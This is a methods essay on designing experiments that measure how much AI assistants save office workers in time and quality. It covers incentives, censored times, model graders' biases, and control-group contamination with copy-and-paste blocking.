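A flat fee rewards rushing. Someone who earns $10 for an email task makes $30 an hour by taking 20 minutes and $60 an hour by taking 10. Hourly pay rewards working slowly, since every extra minute earns money. A quality bonus rewards care, but how much depends on its size. For someone who values their time at $12 an hour, Prolific's standard rate in Noy and Zhang's experiment, a bonus of $1 per grade point justifies up to five extra minutes for one more point. An employer who loses a customer over a careless email would want them to spend longer.

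Becker and colleagues paid developers by the hour. They considered bonuses for finished tasks, but worried that developers would split tasks into smaller pieces or lower their standards. They expected hourly pay to have little effect on how people worked. That is plausible for experts working on their own projects, whose colleagues would see the result, but less so for strangers doing an invented task online.

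Slow work can distort the percentage of time saved even when it adds the same number of minutes in both groups. If a task takes 27 minutes by hand and 16 with the assistant, the saving is 41%. If hourly pay adds 5 minutes to everyone's time, the task takes 32 and 21 minutes, and the saving falls to 34%, although the assistant still saves 11 minutes.

For short tasks, the best compromise is a fixed fee for finishing plus a quality bonus large enough for participants to notice. Ju and Aral paid a $9 fee and offered $100 prizes for producing many good ads, but they awarded only two prizes among 2,234 participants, an average of 9 cents per person.

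### Time limits and unfinished work

Most online experiments need a time limit, or a few people will leave the page open overnight. But a limit cuts off slow workers, and the control group usually has more of them. Statisticians call these workers' times censored because the experimenter knows only that they exceed the limit.

In this invented example, five people in each group do the same task, and the assistant cuts everyone's time by exactly 40%. The time limit is 30 minutes.

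| | Control group (minutes) | AI group (minutes) | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| True times | 15, 20, 25, 35, 45 | 9, 12, 15, 21, 27 | 40% |
| Average of those who finished | 20 | 16.8 | 16% |
| Average, counting unfinished work as 30 minutes | 24 | 16.8 | 30% |
| Median, ranking unfinished work last | 25 | 15 | 40% |

Dropping the people who didn't finish removes the slowest part of the control group and hides more than half of the time saved. Recording 30 minutes for them is better but still understates how long they needed. The median gives the right answer here because it depends only on the person in the middle, and it works whenever more than half of each group finishes. A statistical model for censored data can also use the fact that the people who didn't finish needed at least 30 minutes, but it must assume something about how the missing times are distributed.

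Unfinished work causes the same problem even without a strict time limit. In Stewart and colleagues' trial, only 56% of the product managers completed the hardest task, adding a pop-up comment panel. Access to the AI tool raised the completion rate by 38 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 37% in the control group and 75% in the AI group. Among those who finished, the AI group was 15 minutes faster. The control participants who finished were probably the most skilled, so the true saving was probably larger. Stewart and colleagues list this as a limitation and advise reading the times together with the completion rates.

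Leaving out people who don't finish a task can distort a comparison of completion times. Equal completion rates reduce this risk but don't remove it in a small study. In *SkillLens* (2026), a test of a tool for improving the instructions given to AI agents, nine of ten people finished in each group, with median times of 26 minutes with the tool and 32 without. Those medians exclude the two people who didn't finish. Ranking them last would have kept all 20 people in the comparison.

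The best protection against cutting off slow participants is a generous time limit, set after a pilot so that nearly everyone in the control group can finish. Participants also take the limit as a sign of how long the work should take, and some will use whatever time they have. Telling them that "most people finish well within an hour" puts less pressure on their pace than a 30-minute countdown.

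### Why researchers analyze times as logarithms

Task times cluster at the low end, with a long tail of slow ones. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a trial at Google, 96 software engineers took between 4.4 and 271.1 minutes to do the same task, averaging 104.4. In a group of 48, one person who takes 271 minutes instead of 104 raises the average by 3.5 minutes.

Researchers therefore usually analyze the natural logarithm of each time. This pulls in the long tail, and it treats equal percentage changes as equal, so a drop from 200 minutes to 100 counts the same as a drop from 20 to 10. That suits an assistant that saves a share of the work rather than a fixed number of minutes. Becker and colleagues used the regression

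$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $T_i$ is the time for task $i$, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and $F_i$ is the developer's advance forecast of the time without AI. The forecast accounts for some tasks being longer than others. In an office experiment, each person's time on the baseline task can do the same job.

The coefficient $\beta$ is a difference between logarithms, and $e^{\beta} - 1$ converts it to a percentage change. The published result of 19% corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.174, since $e^{0.174} = 1.19$. The standard error of $\beta$ is about 0.079, so the 95% interval runs from $0.174 - 1.96 \times 0.079 = 0.019$ to $0.329$. Converting both ends gives 2% and 39%, so the interval extends further above 19% than below it. For small effects the coefficient is close to the percentage change, but a coefficient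 of −0.51 means 40% less time, not 51%.

Analyzing the logarithms of task times can show a saving even when total time has risen, if the assistant makes times more erratic. Suppose two tasks take 20 minutes each by hand, but with the assistant one takes 5 minutes and the other, where it goes wrong, takes 40. The log analysis compares typical times in proportion and finds a saving of 29%, but the total has risen from 40 minutes to 45, and the employer pays for the total. The two comparisons agree only if the spread of the log times is similar in both groups. This possible disagreement is another reason to report the average minutes for each group.

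### Timing work done alongside an AI agent

All of these timing methods assume that a person does one thing at a time. An AI agent can spend 20 minutes building a presentation or updating customer records while the user does something else. In METR's late-2025 trial, some developers found it hard to report their time for this reason, and METR considers the times unreliable for those who ran several agents at once.

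In a hypothetical example, a report takes 30 minutes to write by hand. With an agent, the person spends 3 minutes writing the request, the agent works alone for 20 minutes, and the person spends 5 minutes checking the result. The person can also start several reports one after another and check them as they come back.

| Measure | By hand | With the agent | Saving | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
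| Elapsed time, one report | 30 min | 28 min | 7% | How soon will the report be ready? |
| Hands-on time, one report | 30 min | 8 min | 73% | How much of a person's attention does it need? |
| Elapsed time, three reports | 90 min | 38 min | 58% | How quickly does a pile of work get done? |

Elapsed time is the right measure for someone waiting on a single report, but it includes the 20-minute wait for the agent even if the person spends it answering email. Hands-on time leaves out the whole wait, which understates the time used if the person sits watching the agent or loses their train of thought. Where possible, a study should record both. *NeuDiff Agent* (2026) used software logs to divide the total time into the user's and the machine's for an agent that helps scientists analyze crystals. The total, including waiting, fell from 435 minutes for the manual procedure to about 87 with one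 AI model.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated hands-on time for seven of its own staff by counting every ten-minute window in which they typed a message to an agent. A window counted once even if the person was running several agents. This is rough because it counts a ten-second message as ten minutes and leaves out long stretches of reading without typing. The person with the largest estimated saving had more than two agents running on average, while the others mostly had one. METR concludes that trials in which people do one task at a time may understate what AI can do, and suggests letting participants work on several at once. It also cautions that the extra tasks people take on this way may be less valuable.

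An experiment can account for time spent waiting for the assistant by giving everyone the same batch of tasks, letting them work in any order, and timing the whole batch. Participants can then work on other tasks while they wait, and the experimenter doesn't have to decide how much of a wait was useful. The task page should still record when each task was opened and handed in, because timing the batch gives only one total per person.

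The alternative is to give everyone the same amount of time and count what they finish. Ju and Aral gave participants 40 minutes to make as many ads as they could, with either another person or an AI agent as a partner. Those with the AI agent produced 50% more ads per worker, equivalent to 33% less time per ad. Nobody worked alone, so the study compares an AI partner with a human one and doesn't measure what the agent adds to one person's work. A fixed period measures output per hour directly and provides a result for even the slowest workers, but it tempts people to put quantity over quality.

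The period also has to be long compared with the tasks. In one hour, someone who needs 27 minutes per task finishes two, and someone who needs 16 finishes three. That looks like a 50% gain in output, but the true gain is 69%. With ten or more short emails in the period, the unfinished one at the end hardly affects the result.

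## Measuring quality and combining it with time

A time saving means little if the work gets worse, so an experiment also needs to score the quality of each email, summary or table. A page timer measures every participant the same way, but quality scores depend on judgment, and the experimenter's choice of scoring method can favor one group.

### Answer keys, rubrics and ratings

The simplest way to measure quality is to mark each answer right or wrong. Checkers can compare a spreadsheet total with an answer key, so the score doesn't depend on their judgment. They can't score a reply to an angry customer this way because it has no single correct answer.

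A rubric splits quality into parts and describes what earns each mark. Farach and colleagues used one at Gap, where pairs of employees wrote plans for adopting AI. Each opportunity a pair identified, up to three, could earn half a point for each of four things: a clear description, a named system or person, a detailed account of the impact, and an assessment of feasibility. Action steps earned 5 points if an executive could use them as written and 1 point if they contained only buzzwords. A rubric shows which part of the work changed, but it can also favor whoever lists the most items, which is easy to do with an assistant.

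Experienced raters can notice qualities that a rubric leaves out, such as tact. Noy and Zhang hired professionals from the participants' own occupations, did not tell them who had used ChatGPT, and asked them to grade each text from 1 to 7 as if they had come across it at work.

Graders can also compare two pieces of work instead of marking each one. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts ranked unlabelled work from people and models. An office experiment could pair each AI-group text with a random control-group text on the same task. A 50% win rate would then mean no difference. Comparisons can't hit a ceiling the way marks can, but a 60% win rate doesn't show how much better the winning texts were.

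Graders may recognize AI-assisted work even without labels. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that their expert graders may have recognized some models by style, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. They didn't remove these clues because doing so would have changed the work they were testing. An experimenter can ask graders to guess, after marking each text, whether AI helped write it. If they guess much better than chance, their marks may partly reflect their opinion of AI.

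### How many graders each text needs

Three people graded each of Noy and Zhang's texts, and the marks that any two of them gave the same text correlated at 0.44 on average. That is modest agreement, but averaging several graders cancels some of their individual errors. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of $k$ graders from the correlation $r$ between two of them:

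$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

For Noy and Zhang, the Spearman-Brown formula gives $3 \times 0.44 / (1 + 2 \times 0.44) = 1.32/1.88$, or about 0.70. If three other people from the same pool graded the same texts, their averages should correlate with the original averages at about 0.70.

Noisy marks also make the assistant's effect harder to detect. They widen the spread of scores, so the same improvement is a smaller fraction of an SD. In the simplest analysis, the number of participants needed is proportional to $1/R_k$.

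| Graders per text | Reliability when two graders correlate at 0.44 | Participants needed, if perfect grading would need 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 227 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 164 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 142 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 125 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 113 |

Using three graders instead of one reduces the required sample by 85 participants, while using ten instead of five reduces it by 12. Three is a sensible number for short texts, where grading costs less than recruiting.

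Noy and Zhang paid graders $16 for a session of up to 14 texts, plus up to $8 depending on how well their marks correlated with those of other graders of the same texts. At those rates, three grades for each of two texts from 453 people would cost roughly $3,100 to $4,700. The bonus discourages careless marking without penalizing strictness, because someone who marks every text a point lower than everyone else still has a perfect correlation. The analysis can remove differences in strictness as long as every grader sees texts from both groups. However, the bonus also rewards graders for guessing what others will think, which may draw their attention to obvious features such as polish.

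Agreement among graders also depends on how much the texts differ. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. If an assistant makes everyone's emails sound alike, graders will agree less about them, and a pilot that uses only unaided texts will overstate the reliability of the grading.

The reliability formula assumes that graders make independent errors. If all three overrate the same paragraph because it reads smoothly, they agree more, and the calculated reliability goes up.

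### Fluent text that contains errors

A grader can tell within a minute whether a summary reads well, but checking its accuracy requires opening the ten-page report and verifying each figure, which a grader with 14 texts to mark may not do. Before chatbots, clear, well-organized writing was some evidence that the writer had been careful with the facts, but an assistant writes clearly whether the facts are right or not.

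In the trial at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 wrote more persuasive recommendations than the control group but picked the right brand less often. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* attributes this kind of failure partly to models producing wrong answers that users find believable, and such answers can also convince graders.

Noy and Zhang avoided the problem by choosing tasks that didn't need precise facts. They thought asking for one or two facts would feel artificial, and checking every claim in an open-ended research task would exceed their budget for graders. The choice was reasonable, but it means their 0.45 SD gain is in writing and ideas and provides no evidence about accuracy.

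A rubric that counts accuracy as one item among several can hide serious errors. Suppose graders score clarity, tone, completeness and accuracy out of 5 each. A well-written email that promises the wrong refund might get 5, 5, 5 and 1, while a plain but correct one gets 4 on everything. Both total 16, even though the first can't be sent without correction.

Scoring accuracy separately and letting a serious error fail the whole text is better. Before the experiment, the experimenter lists the facts each answer must get right, such as the refund amount and the new delivery date. One person can then check the answers against this list while others rate the writing. Checking a short email against five known facts takes a minute or two, so this is practical for routine office tasks, though it wasn't for Noy and Zhang's press releases.

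### What Farach and colleagues found when they checked a model grader

Many recent experiments use a language model as the grader, but few check it as openly as Farach and colleagues did. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score 887 final documents and earlier drafts three times each, and used the median score. Eight trained people, working in pairs, then graded a sample of the final documents without knowing the model's scores or which group each participant was in. The sample was meant to include 96 documents, but only 61 were graded by both members of a pair.

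| | Pairs' AI plans (out of 22) | Individuals' responses to concerns about AI (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from the model | 13.8 | 17.3 |
| Average score from people | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| Rank correlation, model and people | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Rank correlation, model's score and length | 0.65 | 0.44 |

Across both tasks, the model gave scores 4.9 points higher than people did. If it scores both groups too high by the same amount, the error cancels out when the experimenter compares their averages. Farach and colleagues found no significant difference in the gap between their groups and concluded that it did not distort their results. Their sample is too small to support that conclusion, because 61 documents split across two tasks and two groups leave about 15 in each combination. If the gap between model and human scores varies from document to document with an SD of 4 points, a sample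 that small can't rule out a difference of nearly 3 points between the groups. Everyone in the experiment also had Copilot, so the check can't show whether the gap would be the same for work done with and without AI.

The link between length and quality scores matters more. Pairs who used Copilot as they liked wrote 740 words on average, and pairs who followed the set procedure wrote 454. Adjusting for length cut the estimated difference in scores by about a third, from 4.96 points to 3.34. The adjusted figure isn't necessarily right, since a pair that thinks of more opportunities needs more words to describe them. It is best to report both estimates.

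On the individual task, the model gave full marks to 68% of documents, while people gave an average of only 11.8 out of 20. The model's scores therefore left little room to show improvement, as on the Irish data task. Farach and colleagues then compared the shares of documents with full marks, which were 77% in one training group and 62% in the other. Because they chose this measure after seeing the scores, and many participants had dropped out, the difference is only weak evidence that the training helped.

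The human graders were not a reliable standard either. Despite the detailed rubric, their agreement was only 0.47, measured by an intraclass correlation, which also counts differences in strictness as disagreement. Farach and colleagues also report negative kappas, another measure of agreement, between the model and the human graders. They don't explain these values, which are hard to reconcile with a rank correlation of 0.79.

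### The case for and against model graders

The main argument for using a model as a grader is speed. Patwardhan and colleagues' experts needed over an hour for each comparison, while a model needs minutes. Their grading model agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random guessing would give about 50%, so neither figure is high, but the model came close to the experts. A model can also grade every draft, which let Farach and colleagues track quality at 10, 20 and 30 minutes.

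Models also agree with each other, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks because graders can share a bias. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated at 0.92 with those of the larger GPT-4o. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three models from different companies gave the same verdict on professional work 72% to 77% of the time.

One such bias favors longer text. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models compared summaries of 200 news articles, and the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. That share fell to 57% when the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), several models favored a padded answer over the shorter original, while Claude slightly favored the original.

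The most worrying grader bias in an experiment on AI assistants is a preference for AI-written text, because it would directly raise the AI group's scores. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) reports that models choosing between two descriptions of the same product or paper tended to pick the model-written one. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a re-analysis of that data, reports that models picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges picked them 36% of the time.

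Żatuchin's results suggest that using a grader from a different company than the assistant won't help much. Models favored their own text only about 2 percentage points more than they favored other models' text, a difference that could be chance. Patwardhan and colleagues did suspect their GPT-5 grader of favoring OpenAI's models, because it agreed less with experts about them, but the stronger models were also harder to judge, so that evidence is ambiguous. The models in Żatuchin's data are also old, and current ones may not have the same preference to the same degree.

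### Checks that make a model grader usable

People should grade a random sample of texts from each group without seeing the model's scores. The experimenter then compares the gap between model and human scores in the two groups. If the model scores the AI group's texts 5 points too high and the control group's 3 points too high, the measured gain is 2 points too large, and subtracting those points gives a corrected estimate.

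For pass-or-fail grading, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the correction. Let $q_1$ be the share of acceptable texts that the model passes, $q_0$ the share of unacceptable texts that it fails, and $p$ the share of all texts that it passes. The true share of acceptable texts is

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose that 60% of texts in both groups are acceptable, so the assistant makes no difference to quality. The model passes 90% of acceptable texts. It fails 70% of the control group's unacceptable texts but only 50% of the AI group's, because they read better. It will then pass 66% of the control group's work and 74% of the AI group's, a false gain of 8 points. Applying the formula with each group's own error rates returns 60% for both, while using one pair of error rates for everybody would leave a false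 gain.

The correction adds uncertainty because the error rates are themselves estimates. With 200 human-graded texts, half of them acceptable, and a model that makes errors at the control group's rates, the corrected 60% is uncertain by about 8 points either way, however many texts the model grades. Using only the human grades of 200 randomly chosen texts gives an uncertainty of about 7 points. If the model were right 95% of the time on both acceptable and unacceptable texts, the corrected estimate's uncertainty would fall to about 3 points. Once people have graded 200 texts, a mediocre model grader therefore makes the estimate less precise than the human grades alone would.

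Some problems are easier to fix. Giving everyone the same word limit reduces the advantage of longer texts. If the model compares two texts, the experimenter should present them in both orders, because Zarei and colleagues found that swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs when the model had to choose a winner. Letting the model answer "equal" and asking it to assess each criterion first reduced such inconsistencies by 44% to 65%. The experimenter should also add up the rubric scores separately, since GPT-4o-mini's totals at Gap sometimes didn't equal the sum of the individual scores.

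Planting errors also helps test whether the model is grading accuracy or only the prose. The experimenter changes a price or a date in each of a few good texts and checks whether the model's score drops.

For an experiment with a few hundred short emails, paying people to grade them is affordable and avoids most of this trouble. A model grader makes more sense for long documents or thousands of texts, with people grading a sample.

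### Putting speed and quality into one number

Noy and Zhang reported time and grades separately. Both improved, so readers didn't have to weigh one against the other. Every study should report the two separately, but when an assistant makes people faster and their work worse, a manager also needs to know whether the time saved justifies the loss in quality.

One option is to standardize both measures and average them, counting less time as better:

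$$I = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{Q - \bar{Q}}{SD_Q} - \frac{T - \bar{T}}{SD_T}\right),$$

where $Q$ is a person's grade, $T$ is their time, and the averages and SDs come from the control group. Noy and Zhang's gains of 0.45 SD in grades and 0.75 SD in time would average to 0.60.

An average of 0.60 SD is hard to interpret, and it implies an exchange rate between time and quality that no employer chose. The SD was about 15 minutes for time and roughly 1.4 points for a single grade, so the index would treat one grade point as worth about 11 minutes. Averaging three graders' scores shrinks the SD of grades to about 1.1 points, which raises the rate to about 13 minutes even though the work is the same. An index like this is useful for testing whether there is any overall effect, but a manager can't use it to judge how large the benefit is.

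Psychologists have long combined speed and accuracy by dividing the average time by the share of correct answers. In the example from *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present*, 900 milliseconds at 90% correct becomes 1,000 milliseconds. This ratio can hide a large loss of accuracy. In the brand case from the Boston Consulting Group experiment, the control group took 38 minutes and 84% were right, which gives 45 minutes. The consultants with GPT-4 and a prompt guide took 26 minutes and 60% were right, which gives 43 minutes. They did slightly better by this measure, although 40% of their recommendations were wrong, compared with 16% in the control group. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* reports the same weakness in experiments on people's sense of number, where the ratio mostly reflected response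 time.

### Time to acceptable work

For an employer, the most useful combination is usually the average time it takes to get work that is good enough to use. If the first attempt takes $t$ minutes, a share $f$ of attempts must be redone, and redoing one takes $d$ minutes, then

$$\text{time to acceptable work} = t + f \times d.$$

In this invented example, an email takes 27 minutes by hand and 16 with the assistant. Graders find that 10% of the control group's emails and 30% of the AI group's must be redone by hand, which takes 27 minutes each.

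| | Control group | AI group | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 27 minutes | 16 minutes | 41% |
| Redoing unacceptable work | 2.7 minutes | 8.1 minutes | |
| Time to acceptable work | 29.7 minutes | 24.1 minutes | 19% |

More than half of the apparent time saving disappears. The assistant would save no time if about 51% of the AI group's emails had to be redone.

The time saving depends on what happens to unacceptable emails. If someone can repair one in 5 minutes instead of starting again, the saving is 36%. But someone also has to find them, and if a colleague spends 3 minutes checking each of the AI group's emails while nobody checks the control group's, the saving falls to 9%.

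Graders can supply these figures if the experimenter asks whether they could send the work as it is, would fix it first, or would start again. Those who would fix it can estimate how many minutes that would take. The experimenter should define unacceptable work before seeing the results, because changing the definition can greatly change the measured time saving.

Patwardhan and colleagues made a similar calculation for tasks that took professionals 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 was 90 times faster, but an expert needed 109 minutes to review its work, which was better than the professional's only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the task the other 61% of the time, the process is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI.

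That assumption is harsh, since work can lose a comparison and still be usable. Other experts rated the work in the cases GPT-5 had lost, and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic." If only that share needed redoing, the process would be about 2.2 times as fast. Both speed estimates leave out the time to review the professional's own work, and including it would favor the AI further.

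A failure rate is also harder to measure precisely than an average time. With 100 people in each group of the invented example, the 20-point difference in failure rates has a margin of error of about 11 points. At 27 minutes per failure, that uncertainty alone means the saving could be from roughly 9% to 29%.

Time to acceptable work reflects only the failures that somebody catches. When an email promising the wrong refund reaches a customer, the company loses money and goodwill, which can't be measured in minutes. The write-up should therefore report each group's rate of serious errors alongside the time saved.

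## Keeping AI out of the control group, and what blocking copy and paste does

Measuring time savings or quality gains accurately depends on the control group working without AI. If people in the control group use an AI assistant, which is called contamination, the two groups become more alike and the measured effect shrinks. Contamination is hard to prevent online, where the experimenter can't see what else participants are using. Many researchers disable copy and paste on the task page to discourage it, but this can distort the result in other ways.

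### How contamination shrinks the effect

Suppose an assistant cuts the time for an email from 20 minutes to 12, and everyone in the AI group uses it. If nobody in the control group uses it, the difference between the groups is 8 minutes. If a quarter of the control group secretly use it, that group averages 18 minutes and the difference falls to 6. Researchers can't tell from the two averages that this happened.

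Dividing the effect of assignment by the gap in AI use between the two groups corrects for this and gives the effect of use. Some participants would use AI in either group, and some would use it in neither. Assignment changes nothing for these people, so the difference between the groups comes entirely from those who use AI only if they are assigned to the AI group. The gap in use is their share of the sample, so dividing by it gives the effect on them.

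In Noy and Zhang's experiment, about 80% of the AI group and 10% to 20% of the control group used ChatGPT, a difference of 60 to 70 percentage points. Dividing the 11-minute effect of assignment by this difference gives an effect of use of 15.7 to 18.3 minutes. This estimate applies to the 60% to 70% of participants whose use depended on their group. Noy and Zhang report estimates adjusted for use that didn't match assignment in their supplement.

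Converting those minutes into a percentage takes more care, because the control group's 27-minute average is too low. If 15% of the control group used ChatGPT and everyone worked at the same speed, the averages of 27 and 16 minutes would imply about 29.5 minutes without ChatGPT and 12.6 with it, a time saving of 57% instead of 41%. This is only a rough estimate because people work at different speeds, but it shows that modest contamination and non-use can make the measured saving considerably too small.

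The formula does not restore the precision lost when people in the control group use AI. If 80% of the AI group and 15% of the control group use it, the effect of assignment is about a fifth smaller than if nobody in the control group did, and detecting it takes about 50% more people.

### What the formula assumes

The formula is valid only if assignment affects results solely through use of the assistant, so sternly warning only the control group can violate this condition. It also requires that nobody uses AI only because the experimenter told them not to. This is probably rare, but *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 155 researchers, points out that a warning can prompt the behavior it forbids. Participants must also not affect each other, which is a safe assumption for strangers online but not for colleagues.

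The assumption most likely to fail now is that "use" means the same thing in both groups. An experimenter may build a cheap or older model into the AI group's page while people in the control group secretly use the best model they can get. Suppose 80% of the AI group use the official assistant, which saves 8 minutes, and 20% of the control group use an outside one that saves 14. The effect of assignment is 6.4 − 2.8 = 3.6 minutes. Dividing that by 0.6, the difference in usage rates, gives an estimate of 6 minutes instead of the 8 that the official assistant saves.

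Finally, to estimate the effect of using AI, the experimenter has to know how many people in each group used it. Cruces and colleagues found that 81% of the less-educated participants in their AI group used the assistant, and they suspected 11% of the control group of using an outside one. Dividing their effect of 1.242 SD by this 70-point gap gives an effect of use of about 1.8 SD. If they had missed half of the cheating, the gap would be 59 points and the effect would be 2.1 SD. Their main analysis compared participants by assigned group, so it didn't depend on an estimate of who cheated.

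### How well requests and hurdles work

The best evidence on prevention comes from a randomized experiment, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), which asked 720 workers on Prolific to summarize a medical abstract in at least 100 words. The workers were randomly assigned to nine groups, one for each combination of three wordings of the instructions and three levels of difficulty in using AI. A classifier trained on human summaries from before ChatGPT and on machine-written ones estimated how many people in each group had used AI.

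| Instructions | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request for human writing | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either hurdle cut estimated use from 27.6% to about 16%. A request alone or disabling copy and paste alone lowered use by only about 4 points, which could be due to chance in groups of about 80. When Veselovsky and colleagues pooled the groups, they found that the direct request and each hurdle reduced use.

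The 16% that remained may include some false alarms. In an earlier sample, the classifier labelled 9% of summaries as AI-written even when the worker had not copied or pasted anything. Self-reports are unreliable too, since only 11 of the 31 workers who left clear traces of ChatGPT admitted using it. Showing the text as an image is also an outdated safeguard, because ChatGPT has been able to read images since late 2023.

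The published version, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, reports that people directly asked not to use AI kept about 6% fewer of the abstract's important keywords in their summaries, perhaps because they became reluctant to reuse its wording. If only the control group receives such a request, its summaries get worse and the assistant looks better. A neutral rule for both groups, such as "use only the tools on this page", is less likely to bias the comparison.

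Hurdles may also reduce the time that cheating saves, for example if people have to retype a chatbot's answer. People who admitted using AI finished 22% faster overall, but suspected AI users in the groups with a hurdle showed no statistically significant time saving. The groups were small, so this is only suggestive.

The choice of recruitment platform can matter far more than either measure. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran five versions of a survey about drones and privacy, with 50 people in each. They flagged anyone who copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted into every open-ended answer, or who admitted using AI. In the basic version, this rule flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs. When they asked people on Prolific not to use AI, the rule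 flagged nobody, though with groups this small the drop from 8% could be due to chance.

Xu and Malkin tested disabling copy and paste only on Mechanical Turk. They estimate that at least 27.5% of the 51 people there may still have used AI. Another 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. For 13.7%, the page recorded no keystrokes, which suggests that they had interfered with its scripts. The fall from 84% to 27.5% doesn't measure the block's effect, because the block removed the paste records that the 84% estimate mostly relied on. People who want to be paid for as little effort as possible will switch to bad answers when cheating gets harder. In a timed experiment, those answers would make the control group look faster and less competent than it is.

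Xu and Malkin expect blocking copy and paste to work better on platforms with more conscientious participants. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, found that 45% of people in a pilot on Prolific copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. In their main study they disabled copying and pasting and added several checks for bots, and only 4.7% tried to do either. The 45% overstates AI use, since about 31% of Xu and Malkin's participants copied or pasted, and most of those on Prolific were not suspected of using AI. A few people in the main study still gave identical nonsensical answers after passing every check.

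Rilla and colleagues also warn that talking about AI changes how people behave. Some may add typos to prove they are human, and others may try less because they assume everyone is cheating. Both would lower the quality of the control group's emails.

### Why a clipboard block is a confound

Office workers often copy and paste to move a paragraph, put an order number in a reply or transfer figures from an email to a spreadsheet. Blocking the clipboard slows these tasks, whether or not the person would have cheated. Its effect on the measured productivity gain depends on which groups are blocked.

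In this invented example, people build a table from figures in an email. The task takes 10 minutes by hand and 7 with an assistant. If copy and paste is blocked, retyping the figures adds 3 minutes, and moving text to and from the assistant adds 5.

| Clipboard rule | Control group | AI group | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally for everyone | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 30% |
| Blocked for the control group only | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 46% |
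| Blocked for everyone | 13 minutes | 12 minutes | 8% |

Only the control group has a reason to cheat, but blocking copy and paste for that group alone makes its ordinary editing harder and inflates the assistant's measured benefit. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, used unequal rules of this kind in two experiments where people wrote short stories or product pitches with or without an assistant. Those without AI could not paste anything, while the AI group could paste within its window. Jo and Raghavan were studying how varied the writing was, so the rule probably did little harm to their results. But story writers with AI finished in 18.6 minutes, against 20.6 for those without it, and slower editing could account for part of a gap that small.

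Blocking copy and paste for everyone changes the tool being tested, even though it looks fairer. In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) gave students 45 minutes to work through 24 Python programming practice questions. A randomly chosen half had GPT-3.5 in a chat window beside the questions. During the first experiment, with 107 students, the researchers noticed that the laboratory's software had disabled copy and paste. They repeated the experiment with 69 new students and copy and paste enabled.

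| | Copy and paste blocked | Copy and paste allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent per student in the AI group | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Share of messages asking for a solution | 42% | 64% |
| Practice questions solved, AI group | 16.3 | 18.0 |
| Practice questions solved, control group | 15.1 | 14.3 |

With copy and paste blocked, the AI group solved 8% more questions than the control group, a gap that could be due to chance, compared with 26% more when copy and paste worked. Lehmann and colleagues also saw students misstate questions when they shortened them to type into the chat, and get wrong answers as a result.

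The two experiments used separate samples, so the ability to copy and paste was not randomly assigned. The gains differed by 2.5 questions, with a margin of error of nearly 3 if the groups were about equal in size. The AI group in the second experiment was also about one question ahead before it had any help. The change in how students used the chatbot is much clearer than the change in results. It should carry over to the office, where someone who has to retype a ten-page report before an assistant can summarize it will summarize it by hand.

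Researchers can block copy and paste without disrupting ordinary editing. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) compared people who wrote an essay from four source summaries, either without AI or with various forms of AI help. The study blocked copying only between its own page and other windows, so everyone could still move text within the page. This is the best form of clipboard blocking for an office experiment, as long as both groups have it and the page holds all the documents they need. It doesn't suit tasks in a separate spreadsheet or email program.

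Even a well-designed block on copy and paste only makes outside AI less convenient, because determined people find ways around it and it has no effect on other devices. It also makes cheating harder to detect. Pasting a large piece of text is the clearest sign of outside AI use, while someone retyping a chatbot's answer looks much like someone writing their own. Xu and Malkin also recommend leaving copy and paste on, because they got worse answers when they disabled it.

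### Watching instead of blocking

Behavior logs record pasting, keystrokes and window changes while participants work. They help estimate how much contamination there was, but no single record is reliable. In Cruces and colleagues' experiment, 31% of the control group left the task page, as did 19% of the AI group, who had an assistant on the page and less reason to look elsewhere. A pop-up then reminded them that leaving was not allowed. Some had presumably left to read a message or check the time.

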